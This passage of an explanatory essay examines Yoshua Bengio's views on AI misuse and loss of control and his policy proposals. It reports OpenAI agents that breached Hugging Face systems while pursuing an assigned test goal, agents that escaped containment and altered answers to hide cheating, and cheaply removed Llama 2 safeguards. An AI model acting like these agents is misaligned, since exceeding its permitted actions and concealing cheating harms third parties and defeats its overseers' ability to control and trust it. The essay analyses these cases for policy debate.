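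The breach was not misuse, because nobody intended the harm. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, as saying he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The breach fits loss of control better, because OpenAI did not choose the agents' target or method. The fit is imperfect, because OpenAI had given the agents the goal of solving the test, had asked them to attack software, and was able to stop them once it understood what was happening. The failure was mostly that OpenAI did not notice the problem soon enough, and the company concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

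The breach supports Bengio's argument about contracts more strongly than his other arguments from 2023, because the agents pursued their goal of solving the test in a way that defeated the test's purpose. It supports his argument about self-preservation much less. OpenAI found that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and it did not describe any attempt by them to avoid being switched off.

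The breach is also evidence about misuse, even though it was an accident. Hugging Face could not tell that there was no human attacker. It suspected that someone had either got around the safeguards on a hosted model or used an open-weight one, and it concluded that AI lowers the cost of a long, many-stage attack. Someone with an equally capable model and no safeguards could presumably tell it to do what these agents did unprompted. OpenAI warned that malicious groups may start using collectives of attacking agents. But the breach does not show that OpenAI's customers could have done this with its products. The company maintains that their safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

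### How Bengio read the breach

In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, a September essay for TIME, Bengio (2026) described recent cybersecurity incidents as "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". "Preview" is about right for an event that did limited damage and that people managed to stop. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British safety evaluation had also found agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models taking unauthorised actions online.

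Two days after the essay came out, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents had coordinated "toward goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyber attacks". This is true of the attack on Hugging Face, but it leaves out that the attack was a means to a goal OpenAI had specified. If models are inventing their own goals, developers need to find out where those goals come from, but if models are pursuing assigned goals by unacceptable means, developers need to get them to respect limits, even when a task is impossible without breaking them.

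Some people thought the discussion was overblown. The essayist Venkatesh Rao described a dispute between people who saw the beginnings of a machine civilisation and security sceptics who saw an ordinary failure involving a badly built sandbox, exposed passwords and an irresponsible test. In a newspaper column, Ann Dooms, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, criticised the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for describing the agents in human terms, as successive "AI civilisations".

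The sceptics are right that better security could have prevented the breach, but it was still unusual because the company's own software, rather than an outsider, exploited the poor security while working on a task the company had given it. Bengio's reading doesn't depend on the agents being a civilisation, only on their having done serious things that their operators had not wanted and did not notice in time. OpenAI's own account confirms both.

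### How his emphasis has moved

Bengio has worried about both misuse and loss of control since 2023, but he now spends much more of his time on loss of control. In his testimony, misuse came first, and he treated it as a present danger. He thought loss of control was still a few years off, and he had to assure the senators that it was "real computer science" and not science fiction.

By April 2025, Bengio's attention had shifted to AI agents. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) concentrated on self-preservation, deception and loss of human control. He said he launched LawZero that June because of the dangerous behaviour of frontier models. In the announcement quoted by Fortune (2025), intentional misuse appeared only in a list of dangers that the group's research might reduce, between algorithmic bias and loss of human control.

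Bengio returned to the subject of misuse in April 2026 because of Mythos, and then to agents because of the breach. In September he told AFP that autonomous action was the central threat, and warned of agents that could "get through cybersecurity barriers and enter any company", according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He called the destruction of humanity an extreme possibility, but said even the shutdown of a banking system would be very serious. A criminal gang could also shut down a banking system, so his example applies equally to misuse.

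In a speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September, Bengio listed three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control. He put misuse first but gave it only six words, and he opened the speech with agents that had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. The order of the list is therefore a poor guide to his priorities. He did not explain the order, but he probably put misuse first because every member of the Council already recognises terrorism as a threat.

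He has good reason for the change. In 2023 he could cite people who had got GPT-4 to give bad advice as evidence of misuse, but for loss of control he had mostly arguments. By late 2026 he had a documented case of agents attacking a company against their developer's wishes. The evidence on misuse had also grown, particularly for cyberattacks, but it had not surprised people in the same way.

### Objections to treating the risks together

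Policy can reasonably treat misuse and loss of control separately, because a measure that works against one may do nothing about the other. The clearest example is restricting access, which keeps dangerous models away from criminals. But only OpenAI could use the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a government that licensed customers and ignored what happens inside laboratories would have missed the breach. Similarly, aligning a model more closely with its operator's wishes doesn't protect against an operator who wants to do harm.

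Some measures help with both misuse and loss of control. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left out its filters, which exist mainly to stop malicious users, and it says the safeguards on its products would have caught the agents. Bengio often discusses the two risks together, which is therefore defensible as long as he says which risk each measure addresses.

A broader complaint is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Many of LawZero's funders subscribe to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters tend to focus on catastrophic risks from AI. According to *"Godfather" of AI calls out latest models for lying to users*, critics argue that the movement promotes hypothetical scenarios and ignores bias and inaccuracy. The criticism applies to misuse as much as to loss of control, but it fits cyberattacks poorly because they already happen.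 Bengio included biased algorithms among the three scenarios he gave the Senate but did not mention them at the Security Council.

In the speech, Bengio did address a different suspicion, that companies exaggerate the dangers of their products as a marketing stunt. He said that he understood the distrust, but that many independent experts had validated the behaviour in question. This is fair for the Hugging Face breach, since the victim disclosed it first, and outside investigators examined the agents' messages and confirmed what the agents did in July. He also claimed that the dangers are "imminent", which is a forecast that an investigation of a past incident cannot settle.

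## What Bengio asks governments and companies to do

The Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, so Bengio's proposals are his own. He set out most of them in the second half of his July 2023 testimony, where Bengio reasoned that an AI system can cause major harm only under certain conditions. He grouped these into four factors that governments can influence:

- **Access:** who can use or alter powerful AI systems, and under what rules.
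- **Misalignment:** how far a system departs from what its operators intend and from society's norms.
- **Raw intellectual power:** how capable a system is, which depends on its algorithms, computing power and data.
- **Scope of actions:** how much a system can affect the world, and how well society can limit the damage.

He called these factors "choke points". In a case of misuse, they roughly match the steps towards an attack. The testimony also lists a dozen measures, but Bengio did not assign each one to a factor, so the table below pairs them approximately.

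| Step towards an attack | Factor | Main proposals | Risk they address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a capable model | Raw intellectual power | Registration of large models; limits on sharing sensitive biological data | Registration: both. Data limits: misuse |
| An attacker gets access to it | Access | Licences; restrictions on sharing code and trained models | Mainly misuse |
| The model helps | Misalignment | Screening of requests; independent audits; bans on systems not shown to be safe | Screening: mainly misuse. Audits and bans: both |
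| The help leads to harm | Scope of actions | Limits on what AI systems can do online; controls on modified organisms; countermeasures | Online limits: mainly loss of control. Organism controls: misuse. Countermeasures: both |

Registration would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bengio conceded in December 2023 that nobody knows an advanced system's properties before someone builds it, so regulators need a substitute they can measure. Computing power is a reasonable substitute for general-purpose models but a poor one for specialised biological tools, which can be dangerous at a much smaller size. Limits on sharing biological data would partly address this problem, because developers cannot train a design tool on data they cannot get. Bengio did not say which data he meant. Such limits would also slow down vaccine and drug researchers who need the same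 data.

Bengio pointed out that very few people are allowed to fly passenger jets or hold a security clearance, and that those who are have shown they are trustworthy. He wanted to license both the companies and the people with access to highly capable AI systems. Taken literally, that would have ended public access to frontier chatbots. His 2026 proposal to license frontier AI is much less restrictive, but it does less to stop malicious customers from using a capable model.

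Of Bengio's proposals, the one companies have most clearly adopted is screening requests. He asked for "semi-automated" checks for requests that could lead to terrorism or increase an AI system's power, and the leading American developers now filter requests about biological weapons. The filters sometimes block defenders too, as Hugging Face discovered.

Bengio also suggested strict rules or bans for highly advanced systems whose training might give them goals of their own, a risk separate from misuse. He named reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The industry has instead made this method central to training its best models.

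Countermeasures are the only part of Bengio's plan that still helps once an attacker has an unrestricted model. He wanted neutral bodies under multilateral oversight to run a network of highly secure laboratories in several countries. The laboratories would work on defences against both rogue AI systems and people using AI to do harm. Some of the research would be classified. He said little about what the defences would be.

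Because biological and computer viruses cross borders, he also called for a treaty and a United Nations agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would set common rules on access, safety and cybersecurity. National regulators would enforce them, and trade barriers would put pressure on countries that stayed out. Speaking as a researcher, he told Transformer in February 2026 that an agreement is in countries' "rational interest" because each wants the others to follow rules.

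The nuclear comparison fits the training of a model better than what happens afterwards. Inspectors can look for large data centres much as they look for enrichment plants, but someone can copy a finished model onto a few disks. In his October 2026 letter, Bengio recalled the first attempt to put atomic weapons under international control, an American offer in 1946 that collapsed within a year.

### Making developers prove safety

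In December 2023, Bengio told the Senate forum that governments should treat a potentially dangerous system as unsafe until its developer shows otherwise, as they do with a new drug, so that governments don't have to find the problems themselves. He argued that companies would have a strong reason to invest in safety research if they had to prove safety before they could sell anything. This principle is still part of his proposals.

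Developers would have to make their safety case before full training and again before deployment. The first check matters mostly for loss of control, since a model can do damage while still in the laboratory. The second check matters more for misuse, unless someone steals the model first. Bengio also wanted an off-switch that a regulator could trigger, which would mainly protect against loss of control and reckless developers.

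In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to their releases on their own judgement and went ahead. Under Bengio's principle, they would first have had to persuade a regulator that the safeguards were good enough.

It is hard to say what would persuade a regulator. A drug stays the same during the years its trials take, but the models tested in the 2025 laboratory trial were already old when the results came out. Drug trials also mostly measure what happens to patients who take a medicine as directed, whereas the concern with AI is people who deliberately misuse it. Opioids are a closer parallel, because regulators have to consider who besides the patient might get hold of them.

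A regulator would probably have to settle for tests of a system's capabilities, attempts by outsiders to defeat its safeguards, and a plan for when those safeguards fail. Bengio's wording allows this, because he asked for "appropriate scientific evidence" that a system is "sufficiently safe" and said that safety may never be perfectly guaranteed.

In April 2026 Bengio told Nolan that advanced AI needed a body like the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee development and deployment. In his September speech to the UN Security Council, he asked for licences, a shared system for reporting incidents, and compulsory liability insurance, as in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy.

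Insurance is meant to put a price on risk, since an insurer that expects to pay for an accident will charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it. This should work fairly well for an event like the Hugging Face breach, where the responsible company is easy to identify. It would work less well for misuse, because a court might blame the criminal instead of the developer, and a pandemic could cost more than any insurer can pay. Dattani (2026) suggests in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that the frontier companies own a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards and review incidents because its members' money would be at stake.

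Bengio wants both regulation and liability. For catastrophic misuse he is right, because compensation after a mass-casualty attack is a poor substitute for preventing it. Some opponents of regulation would rather have liability alone. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports liability but rejects it as an argument against regulation.

### Open-weight models

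Almost all the measures above depend on someone controlling the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, no one can screen requests, withdraw a licence or switch the model off. Bengio cites Llama 2, whose safeguards cost only a few hundred dollars to remove. This does not show that Llama 2 could have helped anyone build a weapon, but the ease of removing safeguards matters more as open-weight models become more capable.

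Bengio does not want to ban open release, but in December 2023 he said that a regulator, "not the CEO of a company", should decide whether a powerful model could be released. He compared advanced models to uranium, whose location governments know, but said that nobody could keep track of a model on countless machines. In August 2024 he cited an open model that people were using on a massive scale to make sexual images of children. Its terms of use prohibited this, but its developer could no longer do anything about it.

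Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, is the best-known defender of openness. He had a stake in the matter as chief AI scientist at Meta, which released Llama 2, but his arguments don't depend on it. Open models let outside researchers find flaws, and they let universities and small companies build on work they couldn't afford to do themselves. LeCun mainly fears that a few companies will control a technology through which most people get their information. In October 2023 he complained that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were giving ammunition to companies lobbying against open research.

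In 2024 other researchers, including Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, asked for better evidence. They argued that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning how much they add to what people can already do with closed models and the internet. They found too little research to estimate this for most kinds of misuse. This is a fair criticism of the Llama 2 example. It is harder to apply to future models, because governments would need to know the marginal risk before release and usually find out afterwards.

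In July 2026 most of the AI industry sided with keeping open-weight models available. According to Masnick (2026), a critic of restrictions, Nvidia organised an open letter after the Trump administration considered limiting them. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign.

By then the best open-weight models were mostly Chinese, and Bengio had warned about such models in April. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. This is consistent with Bengio's figure for Chinese models. If these estimates are right, restricting American models delays access to a given cyber capability by roughly half a year, unless China restricts its models too.

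Hedlin proposes that the United States build its own safer open models. These would give users an alternative, but an attacker could still choose the less safe one. Export controls have a similar limit. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, so the controls have to apply at the right points.

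Bengio also wants an agreement with China, and there is some hope of one. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi Jinping called for security and control as well as openness in a July 2026 speech, and argues that Beijing has not settled the balance. A model that helps terrorists would endanger China too. But even a good agreement could not recall the models that people have already downloaded.

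### Restriction and the concentration of power

Bengio shares LeCun's fear of concentrated power. In 2023 he warned that a single closed AI system far ahead of the others would leave democracy defenceless if an authoritarian government seized it, a criminal stole it or its makers lost control of it. He still thinks concentrated power gets too little attention.

Bengio proposed that governments fund several non-profit frontier AI laboratories across liberal democracies. The laboratories would share information so that if malicious people obtained one system, or it escaped control, the others could help defend against it. Their boards would include independent academics, civil society and representatives of other countries. He also wanted a substantial fraction of licensed organisations to have a duty to spread the benefits of AI.

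Spreading frontier models across several laboratories addresses the worry about power, but it makes access harder to control. With five laboratories, a thief has five places to try to steal a model. The laboratories could also end up racing one another, a danger Bengio acknowledged. LawZero, which has some public funding, is the closest to such a laboratory, but it is one organisation, not a network. Its purpose is also different. In *We're Not Ready for AI's Risks*, a December 2025 essay in TIME, Bengio described its approach as building safety in from the start rather than patching it in later, which is mostly a response to loss of control.

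### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defences outside the model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that a model usually lacks the context to tell good uses from bad. A persuasive email might be marketing or phishing, and the model can't tell which from the text alone. They would rather stop phishing with email filters and browser warnings, and other attacks by fixing vulnerable software and controlling the materials and equipment a weapon needs. These defences work whichever model the attacker used, including an open one. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that giving a few companies control over a valuable technology makes society more fragile, and these defences avoid doing so.

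The argument is strongest for cyberattacks, where context is missing and defenders can repair the target. It is weaker for biology, partly because requests for help with a pathogen are sometimes suspicious in themselves. A laboratory supplier can also refuse an order, but if that check fails, the next defence may be a vaccine that does not exist yet.

Bengio in effect replies that governments need both kinds of defence. He asked for "multiple layers" in December 2023 and said that regulation was unlikely to protect perfectly. The countermeasures and controls on modified organisms he calls for are downstream defences of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor favour. He and they disagree mostly about whether the benefits of controls on the model outweigh the drawbacks. They have little to disagree about for open-weight models already in circulation, because only downstream defences are still possible.

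### What became law

Bengio's first big legislative campaign was for California's Senate Bill 1047. Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, described it as an attempt to curb the use of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that the question was whether to let large models make it easier to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon.

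The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. They would also have had to be able to turn off models they directly controlled, so developers of open-weight models would not have had to turn off copies outside their control.

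This was much less than Bengio wanted. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the "bare minimum" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They noted that it had no licensing system, required no permission before training or release, and relied on companies to assess their own risks.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) opposed the bill in *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*, arguing that it would hurt open-source developers and academic research. Bengio replied nine days later in Fortune, in an article that Wiener's office helped to arrange. He said that he had supported open source all his life but did not see it as "an end in itself". He added that companies should not "grade their own homework", although the bill let them assess themselves.

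Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller and specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public a false sense of security. This is a good point about biological design tools, and Bengio had made a similar one. But it is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left the largest ones uncovered too.

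A year later Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, after a working group co-led by Li had advised the state. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The law has no licensing and no requirement to prove safety. It treats the weapons and cyber risks differently:

- For biological and chemical weapons, it covers a model that gives expert-level help in making or releasing one, which is misuse as Bengio describes it.
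- For cyberattacks, it covers a model that acts without meaningful human oversight. That fits the Hugging Face breach better than a criminal who directs each step.

In both cases the harm has to exceed 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. New York adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Nationally, Congress and the president were still "far from consensus" on the government's role in October 2026, according to *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026).

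Bengio had a more direct role in Europe, where he helped write the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, as chair of the expert group on technical risk mitigation. Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

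The chapter lists four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For the first two, which are forms of misuse, it directs developers to consider whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors. This is the argument of Bengio's 2023 testimony, although the AI Act already used similar language about weapons.

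The code also comes closer than the American laws to the burden of proof he wants developers to bear. A developer has to explain to the EU's AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable, but it does not need a licence before release. The liability rules he wants are missing because the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reported renewed calls for such rules in October 2026, along with doubts about whether regulators have the resources to enforce the AI Act.

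The international agency Bengio wants does not exist yet. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) reported that on 13 October 2026 he and more than 400 others signed a letter asking for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems and to record failures. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had recently suggested a "technology stability board" with some of the same functions. The letter is mainly about loss of control, and an agency that tracked only containment failures would not detect a terrorist using a model that worked as its developer intended.

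Bengio's expectations about regulation have shifted back and forth. In mid-September, The News International's *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (2026) reported his view that governments might be approaching a turning point. Three weeks later he wrote that he did not believe sufficient regulation would come in time, even with the companies asking for it. He told the Security Council that the companies could slow down voluntarily but that nobody should count on it. He now asks employees who put safety first to leave these companies.
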